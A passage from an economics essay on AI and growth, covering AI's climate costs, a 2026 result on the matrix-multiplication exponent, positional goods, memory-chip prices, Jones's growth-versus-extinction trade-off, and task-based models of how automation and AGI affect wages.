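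Even a century of growth would require large changes. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris on another century of 3.5 percent annual growth. The world economy would become about 30 times as large, and Morris says the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much.

### The climate cost

Greenhouse gases become a problem long before waste heat does. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, annual growth per person would decline to 1.8 percent. It settles at about 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology, and reaches 4.1 percent in 2100 if AI resembles an industrial revolution.

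| | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (61.8 billion tonnes without AI) | 76.2 billion tonnes | 111.1 billion tonnes |
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost, weak climate policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share lost, warming held to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Share lost, optimal carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

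The first three rows assume that governments do little about emissions, and the shares lost include the cost of cutting them. Data centres cause only part of the increase, because a richer economy also uses more energy overall. AI also helps to cut emissions, but in the industrial-revolution case it would have to reduce the economy's carbon intensity by about 90 percent to offset the emissions it adds.

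This is an externality rather than a limit on wealth. AI remains positive-sum for the world as a whole in every case in the table, though the model omits the distribution of income and so cannot show who bears the losses. The model also implies that climate policy and AI investment support each other, because machines yield less in a warmer world. The loss of a quarter is the least certain figure, because it assumes 4.2°C of total warming, far beyond any experience that could be used to estimate the damage. Growth of 4.1 percent is also well short of explosive.

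### A proved floor in computing

Engineers usually can't tell how far a technology is from its limit. In November 2026 a mathematical result gave an exact answer for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. This is one of the most common operations in computing, and it takes up most of the computing power used by large AI models.

The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting a large matrix into four blocks, and each block into four again, repeats the saving at every level and lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later methods lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes mathematicians'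 long pursuit of an exponent of 2.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4. Other researchers soon reproved the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the steps. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A method with a lower exponent could be used repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately, so no such method can exist.

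The table shows what each exponent implies for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 (1969) | 170 billion |
| 2.371 (2024) | 3 billion |
| 2.25 (2026, the minimum) | 1 billion |
| 2 (now known to be impossible) | 100 million |

The later methods are impractical at this size because of their constant factors, and Maier writes that the result would not change practical computing. OpenAI also proved a lower bound for each matrix size. For these matrices, any exact method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, so none can beat the school method by more than a factor of 2,000.

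Nobody could have predicted this floor from past progress. The exponent had stalled near 2.37, and many researchers still expected it to reach 2. Forecasts that extend today's improvements in AI software could also miss a floor. But this floor applies to only one operation, and AI developers can avoid some of the work by building smaller models or using less precise numbers. Nobody has proved a minimum number of multiplications for tasks such as writing a good legal brief or designing a drug.

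### Goods that cannot multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth cannot give everyone goods whose value depends on other people not having them, which he called positional goods. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. A house by a lake is no longer quiet once other houses line the shore, and a degree helps someone get a job partly because other applicants lack one.

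Suppose ten lakeside houses rent for 10 a year each, and automation then triples everyone's income. People can have three times as many phones and meals, but there are still only ten houses. If people keep spending the same share of their income on the houses, the rent rises to 30. The owners receive 20 more per house, and the tenants are no better housed. The higher rent is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce total wealth, but it means people who own no such property gain less from growth. If a fifth of their spending goes on positional goods like these houses, tripling their income makes them only about 2.4 times better off. People may also put effort into outranking one another, as countries do in an arms race, and that effort is a real loss.

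Growth can also create more ways for people to gain status, since a poor tennis player may be the best gardener in the street. Technology can increase the supply of goods that look fixed, such as land, the traditional example of a fixed input and the basis of Ricardo's theory of rent. Knoll, Schularick and Steger found in *No Price Like Home* (2017) that real house prices in 14 advanced economies hardly rose between 1870 and the middle of the twentieth century, although incomes rose substantially. Better transport had opened up more land within reach of the cities. Prices then climbed steeply, and rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase. Landowners' share of the gains from AI may similarly depend on whether AI makes more places worth living in.

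### Who pays for dear memory chips

Data centres for AI have created a shortage of the memory chips that phones and computers also need. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a December forecast from the market researcher IDC. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026, up slightly from its August forecast of 27.6 percent (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). It expects a further rise of 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. IDC's figures imply that buyers will spend about 13 percent more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25 percent fewer of them.

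The average phone price overstates how much the price of any particular phone has risen. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains, the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. IDC expects 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. If those phones cost $150 on average in both years, the average price of all other phones rises by about 19 percent, while the overall average rises by 50 percent.

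An invented example shows how much of a price rise is a loss. Chip makers can produce 100 memory chips. Each phone needs one, and the rest of the phone costs 350. When a chip costs 50, a phone costs 400 and 100 people buy one. Data centres then bid the price of a chip up to 150, which raises the price of a phone to 500. Twenty people stop buying phones, and the data centres buy the 20 chips those phones would have used.

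| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Chip makers, who earn 100 more on each of 100 chips | +10,000 |
| The 80 people who still buy, and pay 100 more | −8,000 |
| The 20 who drop out, and lose 50 each on average | −1,000 |
| Data centres | 0 or more |
| Total | +1,000 or more |

The people who drop out valued a phone at between 400 and 500, so each loses between 0 and 100. Most of what the buyers lose goes to the chip makers. The total rises because twenty chips go to owners who value them more. The change passes the compensation test, but nobody compensates the phone buyers. "Value" here means willingness to pay, so the data centres' bids are a gain for society only if the AI they run turns out to be worth the money, and a poor family that gives up its only phone may lose far more than a loss of 50 suggests.

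SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, was on the receiving side of the transfer. According to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, more than four times the figure a year earlier, partly because of higher prices. Operating profit was 83.3 trillion won. These figures imply that about 72 trillion of the extra 80 trillion won in revenue became profit. Much of that money came from AI companies rather than phone buyers.

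High profits also give chip makers a reason to build more factories, whereas no price can create more lakeshore. IDC expects the chip shortage to ease somewhat in the second half of 2028, but SK hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

### How much better off more output can make people

Ricardo thought that people would always find something else to want. The Foundation for American Innovation partly agrees. New products can keep demand growing, as when people who tire of pizza switch to hamburgers. But people have limited time to use what they own, as with the comedian Jay Leno, who has only 24 hours a day to drive his many cars.

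Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula for how much wellbeing a given amount of consumption brings. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used several. Write c for yearly consumption, with the present American average set at 1. One of the formulas is

u = 7 − 1/c

The 7 comes from estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so utility today has to be 6. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5, which is half of the possible gain, because even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

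| Consumption | Logarithmic: 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds as much utility as the last, and utility has no upper limit. The choice of utility curve hardly matters for a 10 percent rise in income, but it matters a great deal if AI offers great wealth together with some risk of killing everyone.

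### Growth against extinction

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption, because the 10 percent gain is ten times the 1 percent risk. A year of life is worth six times yearly consumption today, and this ratio rises as people grow richer and have more to lose.

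With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches ten only when consumption is 55 times today's level, so it is best to use the AI for 40 years, at a cumulative extinction risk of one in three. With the 7 − 1/c curve, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. It is then best to stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the threshold falls to five. Today's ratio is already higher than that, so it is best not to use the AI at all under either curve. Jones made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off.

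Jones's second model asks how large a one-time risk is worth taking for permanently faster growth.

| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Constant minus 1/c | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Constant minus 1/(2c²) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so if utility would otherwise stay at 6 forever, a risk of up to one in seven would be worth taking. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, the 7.1 percent given above.

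The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of longer life, because each extra year is worth about as much as the one before it. On this reasoning, the best case for taking large risks with AI depends on medical advances and hardly at all on making people richer. Giving more weight to future generations widens the gap between the two cases. In one such calculation, with infinite consumption and the 1/c curve, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent without longer lives and rises to 91 percent with them.

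Those last figures are a reason to distrust the model at its extremes. In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones notes that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could be better than either accepting the risk or giving up the technology.

The curves also fail at low incomes. The formula 7 − 1/c is negative when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Well over half of the world's people live on less than that, and they do not regard their lives as worse than death. Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk for growth. In the simpler model, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American rejects. Extinction would kill them both,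 so one of them would have to accept the other's choice.

Evidence on wellbeing does not settle which curve is right. O'Neill and colleagues hold that extra income does little for people once they have met their needs. But Matthew Killingsworth (2021), who collected reports from about 33,000 working Americans as they went about their day, found that wellbeing kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond $75,000 a year. He compared richer and poorer people at one time, so some of the benefit may come from rank, which general growth cannot provide. His study also provides little evidence about someone who consumes 55 times the American average.

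## From 1998: when automating a task raises wages and when it lowers them

Automation can enlarge an economy's output and still leave its workers poorer, as when Ricardo's farmer replaces some of his men with horses. In most older growth models, though, technology makes labour or capital more productive at everything it does, which nearly always raises wages. Since the late 1990s economists have also modelled automation as machines taking over particular tasks, which lets them work out when wages rise and when they fall.

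### Moving tasks from people to machines

Joseph Zeira started this line of work in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). In his model, an invention lets a machine do a task that used to need a worker, and firms adopt it only if the machine is cheaper. Firms in a high-wage country may therefore adopt an invention that firms in a low-wage country don't use.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the best-known version in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their example, making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and either people or capital can do each task. They order tasks from N − 1 to N, with the ones people are relatively best at towards the top. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour's share of income is N − I.

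Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.35, so labour's share is 65 percent. Automation that moves I to 0.40 cuts the share to 60 percent. If new tasks that need people then move N to 1.05, while the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom, the share returns to 65 percent.

Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share. Automation lowers that share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labour for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect, and wages rise only if it outweighs the displacement effect. New tasks for people have a reinstatement effect, which raises both labour's share and output, so they always increase the demand for labour. Improving machines at tasks they already do displaces nobody, so it mostly helps workers too.

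### Two machines that replace the same workers

How large the productivity effect must be depends on the rest of the economy. The example below uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the model in *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020).

Suppose an economy has an income of 1,000 a year, of which 100 workers earn 650 and the owners of buildings and other equipment earn 350. Production needs every task in a fixed proportion. Robots then take over a tenth of the workers' tasks, and the displaced workers move to the other nine tenths. The economy can now complete 11 percent more of every task, but output rises by only 7 percent because the stock of buildings and equipment hasn't grown.

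One kind of robot does a set of tasks for 5 percent less than workers cost at their old wage, and another does the same tasks for 80 percent less. The table shows incomes after subtracting the cost of the robots.

| | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Robots 5% cheaper | 627.5 | 374.8 | 1,002.3 |
| Robots 80% cheaper | 681.6 | 374.8 | 1,056.4 |
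| 5% cheaper, after other capital has grown | 653.6 | 388.9 | 1,042.5 |
| 80% cheaper, after other capital has grown | 707.8 | 388.9 | 1,096.7 |

The second and third rows describe the economy before anyone has put up more buildings. Both robots are positive-sum, but the first adds only 2.3 to total income while moving more than 22 from workers to owners. For small changes, wages change by approximately

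a × (π − φ)

where *a* is the share of workers' tasks that the robots take over, π (pi) is the saving in the cost of those tasks, and φ is the share of income that goes to inputs whose supply stays fixed, leaving out labour. Here φ is 0.35, so wages rise only if the robots cut costs by more than about 35 percent. Below that, the harm from crowding the same workers into fewer tasks, with no more equipment to use, outweighs the saving.

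Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines like the first robot, which are good enough to replace a worker but hardly make production cheaper. One of their examples is automated customer service, which many people consider worse than talking to a person. On this view, brilliant machines threaten wages less than mediocre ones. Acemoglu has since used the same framework to forecast that AI will have a small effect on growth.

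The saving also depends on the wage. A machine that costs 19 saves 5 percent if it replaces a worker who costs 20, and 80 percent if the worker costs 95. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made factory workers scarce, than in the United States.

### What happens when capital can grow

In the example, the robots raise the return on buildings and other equipment by 7 percent, which gives owners a reason to build more. The last two rows of the table show incomes once owners have built enough to bring the return back to its old level. Workers end up earning more in both cases, although the so-so robot raises their pay by only 0.6 percent.

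Reaching that point takes about twelve years if capital originally earns 10 percent a year and the owners invest all their extra income, ignoring wear and tear. For the first part of that period, workers with the so-so robot earn less than they did at the start. Allen attributed Engels' pause to a similar wait for capital.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved a much more general version of the long-run result. Their simplest case has one good and one kind of worker. Write Y for output, X for the materials that production uses up, K for capital, r for the interest rate and δ (delta) for the rate at which capital wears out. Total pay is then what remains after paying for materials and capital:

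wages = Y − X − (r + δ) × K

A better technology yields more output from the same inputs. Firms can buy more materials and capital at an unchanged price, so competition stops the suppliers of either from keeping the gain. Labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of, so the gain goes to workers.

With many goods and many kinds of worker, Caselli and Manning reach three conclusions:

- Average real wages rise as long as capital goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show capital goods becoming cheaper.
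- At least one kind of worker gains, even if capital goods do become more expensive.
- If people can move freely between occupations in the long run, every kind of worker gains.

The first two conclusions could hold even if most workers lose. Caselli and Manning note that a government could tax the workers who gain and compensate those who lose, without taxing robots. They also compare economies only after all adjustment has finished, so their conclusions could be correct even if a displaced 55-year-old worker loses for the rest of a career.

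The assumption most likely to fail is that labour is the only fixed input. Suppose the 350 in the example goes to landlords for land that nobody can add to. The results in the second and third rows are then permanent, and the so-so robot lowers wages for good. Caselli and Manning mention another possible bottleneck, a rare earth needed to make robots, whose owners could collect the gains instead of workers. Workers can also lose if new technology weakens competition, so that firms raise prices further above their costs, or if it permanently raises interest rates. The argument also changes if machines can do everything people can, because labour is then no longer scarce.

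### New work in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks kept labour's share of income from falling very low over two centuries of automation, even if automation by itself always lowers it. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread on American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in 1870. Meanwhile, jobs moved from farms to industry, where labour's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890 as factories hired machinists, managers and clerks.

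In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller traced new job titles through eight decades of American census records. They found that most people now work in specialties that have appeared since 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in mid-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Inventions that complement what an occupation produces tend to create new work in it, while inventions that automate its tasks slow the creation of new work.

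Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect contributed to growth in total pay per head of population.

| Percentage points a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per head | +2.40 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in pay per head, with smaller effects included | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the first period, displacement and new tasks offset each other, and pay kept up with output. In the second, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, which had lowered total pay by about 10 percent by 2017. But slower growth in output accounts for nearly three quarters of the slowdown in pay, and the changed balance of tasks accounts for most of the rest. These two factors may be connected, since new tasks also raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it.

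These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital didn't explain, and counted a fall as displacement and a rise as new tasks. Moving tasks to workers abroad also counts as displacement under this method, and stronger market power could be mistaken for it. As a check, they compared the results with direct measures. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs had larger shifts away from labour, while those with more new job titles had shifts towards it. This supports the pattern across industries better than the exact split between displacement and new tasks.

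### Robots in American labour markets

Industrial robots are programmable machines that can weld, paint, assemble and move materials without an operator. They are a good test of the theory because they replace workers in identifiable tasks. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before robots spread, so a zone with many car factories counted as highly exposed. American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as bad labour relations. To avoid mistaking the effects of those reasons for the effects of robots, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

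Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared when factory workers had less to spend. By 2014 the employment loss had shrunk to 0.25 points and the wage loss had grown to 1.13 percent, perhaps because some people had found work again by accepting lower pay.

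Several checks support these local results. The exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Leaving out Detroit, the most exposed zone, made little difference. Other kinds of capital, including computers, had no similar harmful effect.

The national effect is much less certain. Cheaper cars benefit buyers everywhere, so a comparison between zones misses part of the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to account for this and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered national employment by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent. Their model also implies that capital income rose by 1.87 percent. Since capital receives about a third of income, the owners' gain was roughly as large in dollars as the workers' loss.

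The model's assumptions largely determine whether the estimated effect on wages is positive or negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent and put the share of other capital at 33 percent. By the formula above, wages would then fall slightly even if firms could buy any number of robots at a constant price. In their estimates the supply of robots is limited, because local specialists have to install and program them, so wages would rise only if robots cut the cost of a task by more than about 63 percent. They report that reasonable changes to their assumptions make little difference. But the formula holds other capital fixed, so the estimate is of little use for the long run that Caselli and Manning studied.

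### Robots in other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Robots at Work*, reached a more favourable result by comparing 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Robot prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about four fifths between 1990 and 2005. The number of robots per hour worked rose by more than 150 percent. To isolate the effect of robots, they used the share of each industry's work in 1980 that was of a kind robots could later do. Industries with more of this work bought more robots as prices fell.

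An earlier version of *Robots at Work* (2018) estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, nearly a fifth of the total. Average wages rose in the industries that used more robots. Total hours did not change significantly, although low-skilled people probably worked fewer hours. The published version adds that robots lowered prices, which also benefits customers.

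These findings don't necessarily conflict with the American ones. A comparison between industries doesn't count the jobs that disappear from shops near a factory. Average wages in an industry can also rise because its lowest-paid workers have left. But American zones may simply have fared worse than most places.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, tested this by applying the American method to Germany, which has far more robots per worker. Between 1994 and 2014 robots displaced manufacturing jobs there too, though about half as much as in the United States. New service jobs, especially in services for other businesses, fully replaced them.

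Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers through social security records. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who started careers in services when they might otherwise have joined a factory. Many existing workers stayed with their employer and moved to better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave their plant lost significant income, so average earnings hardly changed but the gap between similar workers widened.

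*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. The average effect on both was minimal, but the paper found harm in some settings, including the United States, manufacturing and mid-skilled jobs. It also found that researchers had been more likely to publish negative estimates for wages, and correcting for this left the average effect on wages negligible.

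Together, the studies give good evidence that robots have hurt some workers and places, but little evidence that they have lowered wages or employment in general. The United States looks like an exception, and economists have not settled why. Robots were still rare in the years most of this research covers. The number in the United States rose by only about 120,000 between 1993 and 2007.

### Higher wages with a smaller share

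Labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. To keep average hourly pay from falling, output per hour had to rise by 16 percent over those 32 years, or less than 0.5 percent a year. It rose much faster than that, so average pay went up despite labour's smaller share.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the stronger claim that the falling labour share itself helped to raise wages. A smaller share directly lowers pay, but the automation behind it raises output. They show that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When capital is plentiful, an economy that leaves too many tasks to people wastes some of what its machines could do.

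They estimated that labour's share was above this level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share raised wages by about 2.4 percent, and the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimated that this rise held wages back.

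These estimates depend on an awkward feature of the formula. If the elasticity of substitution is one, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, output per hour is

y = A × k^(1−λ)

where A is TFP, k is capital per hour of work and λ is labour's share. With A fixed, a fall in λ raises output if k is greater than one and lowers it if k is less than one. Their American results imply that k is a couple of hundred dollars. That makes k about 200 in dollars but only 0.2 in thousands of dollars, so the choice of unit decides whether the effect on output is positive or negative. The general point, that wages can rise as labour's share falls, doesn't depend on this calculation, but the 16 percent does.

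*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In its model, better AI raises wages unless AI can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly describe older machines, so they may understate how easily AI can replace people.

Autor and Kausik add that their argument fails if labour's share falls because firms have gained market power or found ways to take a larger cut of existing income. Wages then fall without any gain in output to make up for it.

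### When firms save money and society loses

A so-so machine still adds a little to total income if prices reflect real costs, but taxes can change this. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the American tax code subsidises equipment through tax credits and fast write-offs, and taxes employment through payroll taxes.

For example, a worker costs a firm 30 an hour, and a machine that does the same work costs 32. A tax credit of 4 brings the machine's price down to 28. The firm saves 2 by switching, but taxpayers lose 4, so society is 2 worse off even if the worker immediately finds an equally good job.

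Some workers also earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. A union may have won the higher pay, or the employer may offer it to keep experienced staff. Suppose a worker earns 30 an hour but could earn and produce only 20 in another job. Replacing the worker with a machine that costs 25 an hour saves the firm 5, but the worker loses 10. The firm bases its decision on the wage of 30, although keeping the worker there costs society only the 20 of output the worker could produce elsewhere. Rents therefore give firms the strongest incentive to automate some of the jobs where society gains least from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo developed this argument in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024).

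Both examples are negative-sum, which automation in a competitive economy without such distortions would not be. These examples could also help explain why American productivity growth was weak while displacement was speeding up. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this explanation plausible in their 2019 paper but do not measure it. They also mention that large technology companies are enthusiastic about removing people from production, and that Tesla made a costly attempt to automate everything. They consider, too, that ideas for new tasks may have become harder to find, in which case changing the tax code would help less.

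As a remedy, they propose ending the favourable treatment of equipment, which is compatible with Caselli and Manning's view that governments need not tax robots to share the gains. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated where unions were weak, perhaps because strong unions pressed firms to move people to new tasks instead of letting them go. This complicates the argument about rents, because if high union pay attracted automation, robots should have displaced the most workers where unions were strong.

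## From 2012: wages and ownership if machines can do all work

The robots in those studies took over some tasks while people moved to others. Caselli and Manning's result that workers gain in the long run depends on labour being the only input nobody can produce more of. If machines could do everything people do, factories could produce labour too. Economists have worked out what would then happen to wages, and much of the answer depends on who owns the machines.

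### A better machine and poorer descendants

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, described a technical advance that leaves almost every generation worse off. In their model, people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and invest half their pay in machines and in their own skills. In old age they live on what those machines and skills earn. Machines do the same work as the young, and that work is useful only alongside skilled work.

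Then the machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | Period of the advance | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Income of the old | 13.01 | 49.35 | 20.63 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime welfare of that period's young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

People who are already old when the advance comes get a windfall, and their lifetime welfare (the geometric mean of consumption in youth and in old age) almost doubles to 11.22. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much. The next generation therefore starts with fewer machines and fewer skilled people, and its wages fall further. Output stays 25 percent higher than before the advance, yet everyone born later is worse off. They consume more in total over their lifetimes, but so little of it in youth that their welfare is lower.

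Wages fall only if machines replace the young easily enough. The elasticity of substitution between machines and the young must exceed the elasticity between their work and skilled work, divided by skilled work's share of income. In the example, that threshold is 1/0.4, or 2.5. (The paper's text implies a share of 50 percent, but its figures match 40.) With an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function, the wage could not fall. In *Robots*, a later version, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that a large advance can raise long-run welfare where a small one lowers it.

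Sachs and Kotlikoff cite American incomes as a sign that something like this was already happening. In 1950, men aged 45 to 54 earned 4 percent more than men aged 25 to 34, and in 2011 the gap was 41 percent. Among women, the gap hardly changed after 1970, and trade with China could explain part of the change among men.

Their remedy is a public fund. When the advance comes, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, keeps them and pays the return to the young in every later period. The old still have a welfare of 10.48, compared with 5.76 without the advance. Later generations reach about 16.4 because they can now afford to save.

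### Growth from accumulation alone

In Solow's model, extra machines add less and less because each one needs workers. Trammell and Korinek set out what changes when a machine can fully replace a worker. Output becomes a sum:

Y = A × K + B × L

B is what a worker produces in a year, and A is what a unit of capital produces. If capital means machines that build machines, A is the number of machines each one builds in a year.

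Suppose A is 0.3, people invest 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, growth settles at 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 4 percent a year, without new technology or extra workers. If A is 0.6, growth is 13 percent. If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate, which makes growth explosive in the strict sense. The wage stays at B, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

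Such machines could come into use even if their price never falls. If a robot that does a worker's job costs 200,000 a year and the worker costs 50,000, employers have no financial reason to buy the robot. But if wages grow by 2 percent a year, they will exceed the robot's cost after about 70 years.

Land and other natural resources, which earn less than 5 percent of income today, would slow this growth. If their share stays at 5 percent and technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy can still grow by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when labour is the bottleneck. But the share would stay at 5 percent only if capital could replace resources fairly easily. Otherwise the share would rise towards 100 percent, and growth would slow to the pace at which people learned to use resources better.

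### When workers lose without transfers

Scarce resources matter more for wages than for growth. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, 2017), adding one machine worker to an economy lowers human wages, and the owners of tools and buildings gain exactly what the workers lose. As in Caselli and Manning's model, wages recover if owners can build more, but not if the scarce input is land. Even where wages recover, more expensive housing can leave workers worse off.

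Korinek and Stiglitz also answer the view, which Hicks took seriously, that people ought to have allowed for the risk of new inventions. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would choose a policy under which the winners paid the losers. Nobody sells that policy, partly because it would have to cover inventions that nobody has thought of yet. By the time the danger from AI was clear, the premium would have been very high. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensation supplies the missing insurance and makes the economy more efficient, as judged before anyone knows who will win.

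They accept that it might cost too much to deliver, in which case workers who oppose the machine are acting rationally. Failures in other markets can make things worse. On one interpretation of the Great Depression, better farming drove down crop prices, and farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities. They stopped buying factory goods, so city workers lost as well.

### Restrepo's limit

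*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most complete account of where wages would end up. Pascual Restrepo, who has co-written research on robots with Acemoglu, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. Using AI for everything may still be wasteful, because compute used for one job is not available for another.

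He divides work into two kinds. Output cannot keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance. As compute grows, AI ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, so no weak link remains. Leaving aside the supplementary work that only people do, output is then

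Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is compute, A is the output from each unit of it, and H is all human work measured in compute. Each worker counts for as much compute as AI would need to do the most demanding work that the worker can do. That amount also sets the wage. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the worker to a rival. People in supplementary work earn less than this ceiling, since otherwise AI would replace them.

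For example, take 100 workers, each of whom saves 10 units of compute a year, and let each unit produce 1 unit of output.

| Compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

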